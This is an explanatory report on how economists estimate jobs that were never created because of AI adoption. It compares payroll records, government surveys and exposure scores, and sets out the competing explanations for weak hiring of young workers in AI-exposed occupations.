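# Measuring and compensating jobs never created because of AI automation

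## Jobs lost and jobs never created

When an employer uses artificial intelligence to do work that people used to do, it may need fewer staff. It can reduce their number without dismissing anyone, by leaving a post empty when someone resigns or by dropping a plan to recruit. A forgone job is one that would have existed without AI adoption but does not, though nobody was dismissed from it. Economists have been looking for such jobs since generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) spread through offices after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human-resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

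A laid-off worker can document the loss with a dismissal letter and a last pay slip, but no such records exist for a job that an employer never offered. Any attempt to compensate people for forgone jobs therefore starts with an estimate of how many there are, and that estimate starts with simple bookkeeping.

### How employment falls short without a layoff

Employment in any group of workers changes according to an identity, which is to say an equation that holds by definition:

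employment next period = employment now + hires − separations + net ageing into the group

Hires are people joining an employer during the period, and separations are people leaving one, whether they quit, retire or lose their jobs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, include the last term because they follow workers by age. For a whole firm it is zero. For workers aged 22 to 25 it is the number who turn 22 while in work, less the number who turn 26. (In their data it also absorbs some differences between official definitions of employment.)

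US employers made 5.4 million hires in October 2026 and recorded 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), so employment grew by about 200,000. Most of those separations were not layoffs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) put the month's layoff rate at 1% of employment, near a historic low, and the quit rate at 2.1%. A firm that lost 2.1% of its staff to resignations every month and replaced none of them would shrink by about 22% in a year without dismissing anyone.

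Suppose a firm with 100 employees answers customer enquiries for other businesses. It buys an AI system that handles the routine ones, and now needs five fewer people than it otherwise would.

It could dismiss five employees. The identity then reads 100 + 0 − 5 = 95, and five people have lost their jobs.

Or five employees might resign to work elsewhere. Before the AI system, the firm would have hired five replacements, a practice known as backfilling, but now it hires nobody. Headcount is again 100 + 0 − 5 = 95, although all five left voluntarily.

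Suppose instead that nobody leaves, but the firm cancels five posts it had planned to add for a new client. Employment stays at 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, whereas without AI it would have been 105.

Finally, a founder who would have opened a rival firm with five employees may find that she can run the business alone with AI tools. The firm's employment then stays at zero instead of rising to five.

Each of these four cases leaves the economy five jobs short. Only in the first did anyone lose a job; the fifteen jobs missing in the other three are forgone jobs. Meng and Chen point out that a hiring freeze, a decision not to replace workers who leave, and a round of dismissals can all produce the same level of employment but harm different people. Dismissals harm people already inside the firm, while the other two harm outsiders.

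### What the standard records contain

The United States collects a lot of data on jobs, but hardly any of it covers jobs that were never created. The table shows how the example would appear in each of the five main kinds of record.

| What happened | Layoff notices | Unemployment claims | Job-openings survey | Payroll records | Establishment job gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five employees dismissed | None at this size | Up to five | Five layoffs | 95 staff | Loss of five |
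| Five leavers not replaced | None | Normally none | Five quits, no openings | 95 staff | Loss of five |
| Five planned posts cancelled | None | None | Nothing | 100 staff | Nothing |
| Firm of five never opens | None | None | Nothing | No record | Nothing |

Layoff notices are the narrowest of these. Federal law generally requires an employer with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' warning of a plant closing or mass layoff, which in most cases means at least 50 jobs at one site, so five dismissals fall far below the threshold. Unemployment insurance covers smaller job losses because it pays people who lost a job through no fault of their own. But people who quit normally do not qualify, and a graduate whom the firm never hired has no earnings on which to base a claim.

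The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* asks employers each month about openings, hires and separations. It counts an opening only if a specific position exists, work in it could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. It therefore excludes a post that a manager had tentatively planned for next spring, and a vacancy that the firm decided not to advertise. If the firm had advertised the five posts and then withdrawn them, they would drop out of the next month's count with no record of the reason.

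Payroll records can show more about who is missing. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Meng and Chen use, give employment, hires and separations by age group, industry and state (and they count hires in more than one way, which matters later). Private payroll companies have more detailed records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, with ages and, for about 70% of them, job titles. Their main sample contains only firms that ADP observed in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so it excludes businesses that opened after January 2021 as well as those that never opened. They get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not fully reflect the formation of new businesses.

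The last column of the table concerns job creation, which differs from hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) totals the jobs gained at establishments that open or expand and, separately, the jobs lost at those that close or shrink. In the last quarter of 2025, gains came to 7.8 million jobs, 1.6 million of them at newly opened establishments, and losses came to 7.2 million. The Bureau's *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026* gives the newest figures. An establishment whose headcount does not change adds to neither total, so the firm that cancelled five posts is not counted.

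Statistics on job creation can miss the loss of entry-level jobs. Suppose five junior employees leave a 100-person firm and it hires five experienced ones in their place. The survey of openings and turnover would record five hires and five separations. The establishment figures would show no jobs gained or lost because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* explains, they do not account for changes inside an establishment that keeps its employment constant.

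### The missing job and the person without it

A forgone job does not necessarily leave someone out of work. If the 100-person firm cancels five posts, the five people who would have filled them do something else. Some take a job, perhaps a worse one, at another firm and may displace another applicant. A March 2026 study by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory notes that young people whom employers did not hire may be staying in their existing jobs, taking different ones or going back to school.

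Unemployment is a poor measure of forgone jobs. Many young people are looking for their first job, so the official household survey cannot classify them by previous occupation. Some stop looking and leave the labour force, so they no longer count as unemployed. The unemployment rate of recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to figures SIEPR cites. But that rate includes both people who would have found work without AI and people who would not.

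It is also usually impossible to identify the people who lost out, even when the number of missing jobs can be estimated. Five advertised posts might have drawn several hundred applicants, but when the posts never appear, no employer chooses among those applicants.

### Why the number has to be an estimate

Nobody can observe how much employment or hiring there would have been without AI, so identifying forgone jobs requires an estimate, which economists call the counterfactual. Subtracting actual employment from counterfactual employment gives the total shortfall. This total includes the jobs of people whom employers dismissed because of AI, so forgone jobs must still be separated from lost ones.

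Even inside a single firm, the counterfactual is uncertain. The manager who cancelled five posts can say that she had planned them, but she may not know how many she would have cancelled without AI. If her new client had also cut its budget, she might have cancelled two anyway, and AI would account for only three.

At the national level, SIEPR lists several other possible explanations for reduced hiring, all from around the same time as generative AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Many firms had overhired during the pandemic. Remote work made it harder for new recruits to learn on the job, which may have made inexperienced workers less attractive to employers. Any of these could reduce hiring in the same kinds of office work that AI affects.

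A rise or fall in the raw figures therefore shows little about AI's effect on jobs. Irwin reports that job openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields that seem vulnerable to AI. But openings might have risen further without AI, and a fall could have had other causes.

The usual remedy is to use workers whom AI affects less to estimate what would have happened without it. If jobs that AI can do and jobs that it cannot do would otherwise have moved together, the gap that opens between them measures AI's effect. That is a strong assumption, and the method also requires a way to decide which jobs AI can do.

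### AI exposure scores

An occupation's AI exposure score reflects how many of its tasks AI could do, or how many of them people use AI to do.

One method is to rate tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation, with 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to assess whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could achieve this alone, one half if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. A job with 40% of tasks scoring 1, 40% scoring one half and 20% scoring 0 gets 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6.

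The weight of one half in that scheme is a convention. The same job would score 0.4 if tasks that need extra software counted for nothing, and 0.8 if they counted in full. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) repeats this exercise for the whole US workforce, counting workers as exposed if their occupation scores above 0.5. Using the 2023 ratings, it finds 36.2 million exposed workers with a weight of one half, 5.5 million with a weight of zero, and 74.1 million with a weight of one. We cannot determine the right weight from evidence about AI, because the choice depends on how much credit to give to software that does not yet exist.

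The ratings also become outdated. Researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, long after far more capable systems had replaced GPT-4. Mouchel and colleagues had newer models rate the tasks again, with current evidence about each task and an adjustment for actual use. The score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

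The other approach measures what people do with a chatbot. Anthropic's study counts the tasks that were rated feasible in 2023 and that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude carries out by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings covered 94% of tasks, while observed use covered only 33%.

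Observed use is measured from one company's product, so it misses, for example, a law firm that relies on a specialist legal tool. It is also not independent of the task ratings, because it uses them as a filter. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a study of working conditions in exposed occupations, concludes that a hybrid score of this kind cannot serve as independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

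Neither type of score shows whether a particular employer has bought or used an AI system, or whether it would hire fewer people if it did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that when workers become more productive, employment in their occupation can rise or fall, depending partly on how much more of the product customers buy as it gets cheaper. A well-known index of the jobs that could move abroad also gives reason for caution. It marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth a decade later, according to Anthropic's study.

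### Why new entrants bear the most

People who already have jobs stay employed until they leave or are pushed out, but people starting their careers can enter employment only through the hiring term of the identity. A firm that freezes recruitment therefore keeps out everyone who doesn't already work there, without removing existing staff.

When a firm stops recruiting, ageing makes its youngest group of workers shrink faster. Suppose a firm employs 40 people aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year the ten oldest turn 26 and move into the next age group. If the firm stops recruiting, the younger group falls to 30 workers after one year and 20 after two, even if nobody quits or loses a job. An older group that spans ten or twenty years of age loses a much smaller share of its members this way, and it gains the people who age out of the group below.

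A low quit rate makes things harder still for entrants, since fewer people leaving means fewer places to refill.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the more AI-exposed occupations in their data was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. They present this figure as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused. They acknowledge that even without AI, a general slowdown in hiring could hit young people in exposed occupations hardest, because those occupations more often require a degree and so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later. But they find a similar pattern in jobs that require no degree, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation.

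## Estimating the shortfall by comparing groups of workers

The simplest way to construct a counterfactual is to measure how fast employment grew in some period before AI and extend that growth to the present.

### Extending a past trend

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group that former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published an estimate of this kind in November 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise it in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5% of the expected total.

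White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The estimated shortfall in white-collar jobs is about 1.5 million, because it also includes 800,000 jobs that employers would have added above the April 2023 level. Counting only the fall in employment would miss more than half of the shortfall.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend, however. Almost seven years separate the end of 2019 from the report, so a small error in the growth rate adds up. An ageing population, for example, might have slowed white-collar employment growth by 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019, even without AI. The expected total would then be about 32.9 million, and the shortfall would be 1.0 million instead of 1.5 million.

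A trend line also cannot separate causes. The gap includes the effects of everything that has happened since 2019, and the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may account for some of it. Their comparison across industries points more specifically to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while it hardly changed across the broader economy.

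### Comparing young workers in different jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues build their baseline entirely by comparing groups of workers. They rank occupations by the 2023 exposure scores and divide them into fifths, from least to most exposed. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%.

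If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, their employment would stand at 1.10 times its starting level, but it stands at 0.89 times that level. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, employment is 19% below the baseline. This is the kept-pace shortfall. (The two growth rates differ by 21 percentage points, which is a larger number because it is a share of employment in November 2022, not of the higher baseline.)

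The table shows this calculation for every 100 young workers in the payroll sample. In November 2022, 57 of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI.

| Per 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if all jobs had grown 10% | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 12 |
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 0 |
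| All jobs | 100 | 98 | 110 | 12 |

The number of exposed jobs fell by about six, but it is about twelve below the baseline. Total employment in the age group fell by only about two, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. The payroll data suggest that most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, not from people leaving.

The baseline assumes that AI did not change employment in the less exposed jobs, which is doubtful. A graduate who cannot find work as a junior programmer may become a restaurant manager, adding to the growth of the less exposed group. Suppose that two of the 4.3 extra jobs in that group went to people like this. Without them, the group would have grown by about 5% instead of 10%. The exposed group would then have needed only about 60 jobs to keep pace, and about nine would be missing. This movement of workers therefore makes the shortfall look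 larger in two ways, by shrinking the exposed group and by raising the growth rate it is expected to match.

The Stanford team used to headline regression estimates, which put the relative decline at 13% on data to July 2025 and 16% on data to September 2025. They now prefer the kept-pace shortfall because it requires no modelling choices, though it still depends on other choices, such as the starting month and the line between more and less exposed jobs. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the measure gives a consistent series. The shortfall was 15% on data to July 2025 and has since grown to 19%. Fortune (2026) reports that the team and ADP now track the pattern on a public dashboard that covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations.

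None of these figures is nationally representative. The sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale trade, and underrepresents retail and hospitality. It also has a larger share of workers in AI-exposed occupations than national surveys do. Multiplying twelve per hundred by the number of young workers in the United States would therefore give a meaningless total.

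### Experienced workers and the hiring-freeze problem

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change over time from another's. The estimate includes the effect of anything that hurt the exposed jobs more than the others, even if it was unrelated to AI.

One way to look for such other causes is to compare younger workers with older ones in the same occupations. A slump in banking or software should hurt 40-year-olds as well as 23-year-olds. But employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, similar to its growth in other jobs.

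Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations directly with the least exposed fifth, one age group at a time. They calculate how much employment changed in each occupation, and give large occupations more weight. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed fifth lagged by 17.9 percentage points. At ages 26 to 30 it lagged by 4.8 points, at 31 to 34 by 1.4 points, and at 35 to 40 not at all. Only the figure for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero. (This estimate uses firms that ADP observed from 2018 onwards and leaves out the middle fifths, so its closeness to 19% is a coincidence.)

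A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group of workers fastest, whatever its cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, calculate that in a profession with equal numbers at every age, a year's freeze would cut the 22–25 group by 25% and leave the older groups the same size. So although steady employment among experienced workers is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations, it cannot show why employers stopped recruiting.

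The paper, by two economists at Google, argues that this kind of freeze happened. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) similarly describes a labour market with little hiring and little firing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that workers did not start ageing out of the group at a noticeably different rate. They also point to groups that a freeze should affect about equally in exposed and unexposed work, such as workers in jobs that require no degree and workers aged 18 to 21. The younger workers show a similar pattern, although their sample is smaller and the figures more volatile. A uniform freeze is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a freeze may have affected exposed occupations more for some other reason, most obviously interest rates.

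### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet use more than 238 million online job postings to show that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The peak coincided with the first rise in interest rates and came more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

Employment fell too early for AI to be a convincing cause. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers, the Stanford study's leading examples, had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had released the interface that let companies build ChatGPT into their own software only that March, and the business version of ChatGPT came out in August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

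Exposed occupations are also concentrated in different industries from other occupations. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. Postings for junior roles did not fall further than postings for senior ones, although one would expect them to if AI were replacing beginners.

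In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month, which controls for anything that affects a whole firm at once. With this method, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they concede that other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall. This matters for any count of forgone jobs, because the 19% shortfall starts in November 2022 and so includes those early losses.

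They give less weight to interest rates as an explanation for the gap. Employment in AI-exposed occupations is, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than in other occupations, according to an existing measure. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Holding this measure constant reduces the gap from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

That result offers limited reassurance because the measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and, as the authors acknowledge, mostly captures effects on the production of goods, whereas the dispute is about office work. The measure also does not distinguish young workers from older ones. Better evidence is that young workers in exposed jobs kept falling further behind through mid-2026, even as interest rates stabilised and then came down.

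*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, provides a separate check by using government records by age, state and industry instead of ADP's payrolls. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, so they probably contributed, particularly at the start, but don't seem to account for most of it.

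### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already diverging before 2022. During the pandemic, people in exposed jobs could often work from home, and employment in these jobs rose sharply relative to other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative gain for young workers at about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and the peak in mid-2020. Since then, exposed jobs have lost about 30 points.

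The end of the boom does not seem to explain all of the later fall. The first 13 points returned exposed jobs to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. If the boom's end were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years and took exposed jobs another 17 points lower.

This argument addresses a temporary boom but not a long-running decline. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic and suggests remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons.

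### Remote work and education

To test such explanations, the authors compare occupations that are alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table shows the resulting gap, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25. The two columns use firms that ADP observed continuously since 2018 and since 2021, respectively.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
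|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Remote work makes only a small difference here. The pattern also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. But the question is still open. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler find that remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and weak employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll records, even when they closely followed the same procedure, and they attribute the disagreement to differences in the data.

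Holding education constant makes by far the largest difference, cutting the gap roughly in half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other. With all three factors held constant, the first column's estimate is −8.0, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The true gap could therefore be anything from about 19 points to slightly below zero, which is consistent both with no AI effect and with one as large as the unadjusted figure.

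Whether the smaller estimates are better depends on why education matters. Education could be a confounder, meaning that it is correlated with AI exposure and lowers employment for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, young people who were students during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have become less keen to hire recent graduates. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, so employment in them would then have suffered even without AI, and it would be right to hold education constant.

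But education may be part of how AI reduces hiring. Generative AI is good at what people have written down, which is most of what formal education teaches, so employers might stop hiring graduates because AI can supply what they learned. Holding education constant would then remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without controlling for education as the ends of a range, roughly 9 to 18 points in their main sample.

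The evidence is mixed. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, which weaker graduates cannot explain. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell at every level of AI exposure, with little difference between levels, which looks more like trouble for graduates in general. However, no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there is no truly unexposed group of graduate jobs to compare with.

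The strongest evidence that AI is responsible for the shortfall comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Occupations in which people mostly hand over tasks lost more young workers. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, under 4 points less at ages 26 to 30, and almost no difference above 40. A general decline in demand for graduates would not obviously produce this pattern. The pattern for collaborative use is less clear and differs between releases of the usage data.

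Researchers using ADP's data compare states, because ADP anonymises its clients and they cannot tell which firms adopted AI. In the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their labour force, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states that use Claude least. States that use a lot of AI probably differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

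### Weaker results in national surveys

Sceptics can also point out that the gap is hard to find outside payroll data. Some of their best evidence comes from Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the Stanford study. Earlier in 2025 he published his own study of the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that his study found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations.

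Chandar explained the discrepancy to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. The survey works well for the whole economy, but it includes very few people in groups such as software engineers aged 22 to 25, so it provides little information about them. This is a good reason not to treat his earlier result as proof that there is no gap. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas Fed, finds a link between exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers, and concludes that the effect on total unemployment has been slight.

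The American Community Survey also differs from the ADP sample, and it is too large for sample size to explain the difference. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey's gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this comparison themselves. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match the ADP sample, changes little.

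The two sources agree in the industries where AI would be expected to matter most. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 23.1 points in the payrolls and 21.3 points in the survey. They disagree mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than unexposed ones. Part of this may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's overall gap from 2.2 points to 4.7, still far below the 13.2 in the payrolls. The authors conclude that the direction of the gap holds nationally but that its size seems specific to ADP's sample. This matters for estimating forgone jobs nationwide, because the estimate depends on the size of the gap.

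### Young people without degrees

If AI were holding back young workers, we would expect graduates to fare worse than non-graduates, because graduates do more of the work that AI can do. Ozimek and Goldschlag tested this in *AI and Young-adult Jobs* (2026) using the share of all 22-to-25-year-olds who have a job, which, unlike the unemployment rate, does not improve when people give up looking for work. The share fell for both groups, and slightly more for non-graduates, whether or not students were included. They argue that the puzzle is why young people in general are falling behind.

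The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment rates. Young graduates are more exposed to AI than young non-graduates (1.00 against −0.61 on a standardised index), yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. SIEPR finds the same across workers of all ages. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

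The newest test is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Fairlie and Wu chose June to August 2026 because graduates enter the job market in summer and 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use at work to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result. Occupations that allow remote work showed some increase.

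One objection to these findings is that AI could be hurting non-graduates too, which would make them a poor comparison group. About 12% of young non-graduates work in office and administrative support, compared with 10% of young graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute, and many of these jobs are highly exposed to AI. Ozimek and Goldschlag think too few workers are affected, since customer service representatives made up only 2.7% of employed 22-to-25-year-olds in 2018–21 and data entry workers 0.2%. Counting all office support jobs makes the objection stronger, but AI still seems unlikely to account for most of the weakness among non-graduates.

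The surveys and the payroll records do not necessarily contradict each other, because someone who misses out on an exposed job may take another one and never count as unemployed. Still, a shortfall of twelve jobs for every 100 young workers would be hard to miss in national unemployment figures unless most of those affected had found other work. Many of them probably did, and the national shortfall is probably also much smaller than in ADP's sample.

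### Work that payrolls do not record

Some of the missing payroll jobs may have turned into self-employment, as Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2026. In her written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce*, she accepts that the clearest signs of trouble concern young people entering occupations exposed to AI, but argues that the evidence does not show that AI is the main cause.

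Her own research finds that the number of people working for themselves without employees rose by 20% in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–23 and 2025, but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Applications to start businesses that showed no sign of planning to hire rose by 26.8% in exposed sectors between early 2024 and early 2026, and fell by 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade.

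If a young designer freelances with AI tools instead of joining an agency, ADP's records would show one job fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a related concern, that work may be moving to new and small firms outside their sample. Palagashvili's figures cover workers of all ages, so they do not show how many 22-to-25-year-olds turned to freelancing. She also cannot tell whether the newly self-employed preferred to work for themselves or did so because no one would hire them. The agency job is missing in both cases, but only workers who could not get hired might have a claim to compensation.

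## Telling fewer hires from more exits

The 19% shortfall in ADP's payrolls is in the number of young people working in exposed jobs. Employers could have hired fewer people, or more people could have left. Any scheme to compensate for forgone jobs has to distinguish between the two.

The employment identity suggests a procedure:

1. Measure how much employment in the young group changed over the period.
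2. Count hires and separations in the same period, and allow for people who entered or left the age band on a birthday.
3. Compare each flow with its normal level, because people join and leave firms all the time.
4. Do the same for a comparison group, such as older workers or young workers in less exposed jobs, and subtract.

If hires were below normal and separations were not above normal, the shortfall comes from missing hires. But "hire" and "separation" each have more than one definition.

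### Which hires and which departures

Much of the evidence comes from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the US Census Bureau builds from the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. These records contain each worker's pay from each employer in each quarter but no start or end dates, so the Bureau infers hires and separations from the pattern of pay. According to *Quarterly Workforce Indicators 101* (2011), a worker counts as hired in the second quarter if the employer paid them in that quarter but not in the first. They count as separated in the second quarter if the employer paid them then but not in the third. (A lifeguard who returns to the same pool every June therefore adds to the count of hires every summer, although the Bureau classes the return as a recall and not as a new hire.)

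Someone who starts in April and leaves in May counts as both a hire and a separation. The Census Bureau also publishes a narrower pair of counts that exclude such people, covering only hires who are still employed when the quarter ends and separations from jobs held when it began. Its *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* documentation recommends the narrower pair because very short jobs add noise to the broader counts.

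The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young people, and compare an ordinary quarter with a bad one. (The numbers are invented, and nobody changes age band.)

| | Ordinary quarter | Bad quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start and leave within the quarter | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| All hires | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All separations | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Hires still employed at quarter end | 15 | 11 | −4 |
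| Separations from jobs held at the start | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Net change in employment | 0 | −4 | −4 |

An analyst who counts all hires and all separations will conclude that hiring held steady and four more people left, while one who uses the narrower pair of counts will conclude that departures held steady and firms hired four fewer people. Both calculations are correct, and both show four jobs missing.

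Two different events would produce this table. The firms might have offered four short temporary contracts where they used to offer lasting jobs. Or they might have recruited as usual and then dismissed four extra people within weeks, in which case four people lost jobs. The narrower counts cannot distinguish these cases and, as Meng and Chen caution, do not measure how long jobs last. A job held from 28 March to 3 April spans the end of the quarter, while a longer one held from 2 January to 20 March does not.

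A rise in separations doesn't prove that jobs were lost, because wage records don't distinguish resignations and retirements from dismissals. When more people than usual resign and the firm doesn't replace them all, the extra separations account for the fall in employment, but the jobs left unfilled are still forgone jobs.

### Counts and rates

Researchers can report hires as a number or as a rate, which is the number divided by employment. The rate can return to normal while the jobs are still missing.

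If we ignore ageing, a firm with 100 young workers, 40% of whom leave each year, needs to hire 40 a year to keep the group the same size. If it cuts hiring to 30 a year, the group shrinks until it reaches 75, when 40% leaving is also 30 people. The hiring rate is then 30 ÷ 75 = 40%, the same as before. The number leaving each year has fallen from 40 to 30, which looks like an improvement, but the firm has 25 fewer jobs for young workers.

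Something like this seems to have happened in exposed industries. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker finds that hires of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industry-state combinations dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low, and that this was the main cause of the 12% fall in their employment. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms employed fewer young people.

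Meng and Chen rebuild these statistics for young workers in the most exposed fifth of industries, relative to young workers in other industries. By early 2025, the number of hires still employed at quarter end had fallen by about 18%, but the corresponding hiring rate had fallen by only 6%. The number of separations from jobs held at the start of the quarter had fallen by about 15%, and the separation rate by 1%. Fewer young people left exposed industries mostly because fewer worked there, and each was about as likely to leave as before. For young workers alone, the government records point to fewer hires rather than more exits.

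A drop this sudden raises the same objection about timing as the payroll figures. Employers might have held back in anticipation, or something else might have changed around the same time. Tucker finds no evidence that rising interest rates, the obvious candidate, can explain the rapid fall in hires. Replacement hiring of young workers also fell abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with that of older workers in the same industries.

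### Payrolls and household surveys

The ADP payrolls are monthly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker on the payroll one month is gone the next. They add up twelve months of each and divide by the headcount at the start of that period.

Since 2022, separation rates have fallen for young workers in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. Hiring rates have fallen too, and a gap between the two groups opened after 2022. Falling separations on their own would have helped employment in exposed jobs to keep up, so the fall in hiring has to account for the whole of the gap. (Ageing out of the group and switching occupation changed too little to matter.)

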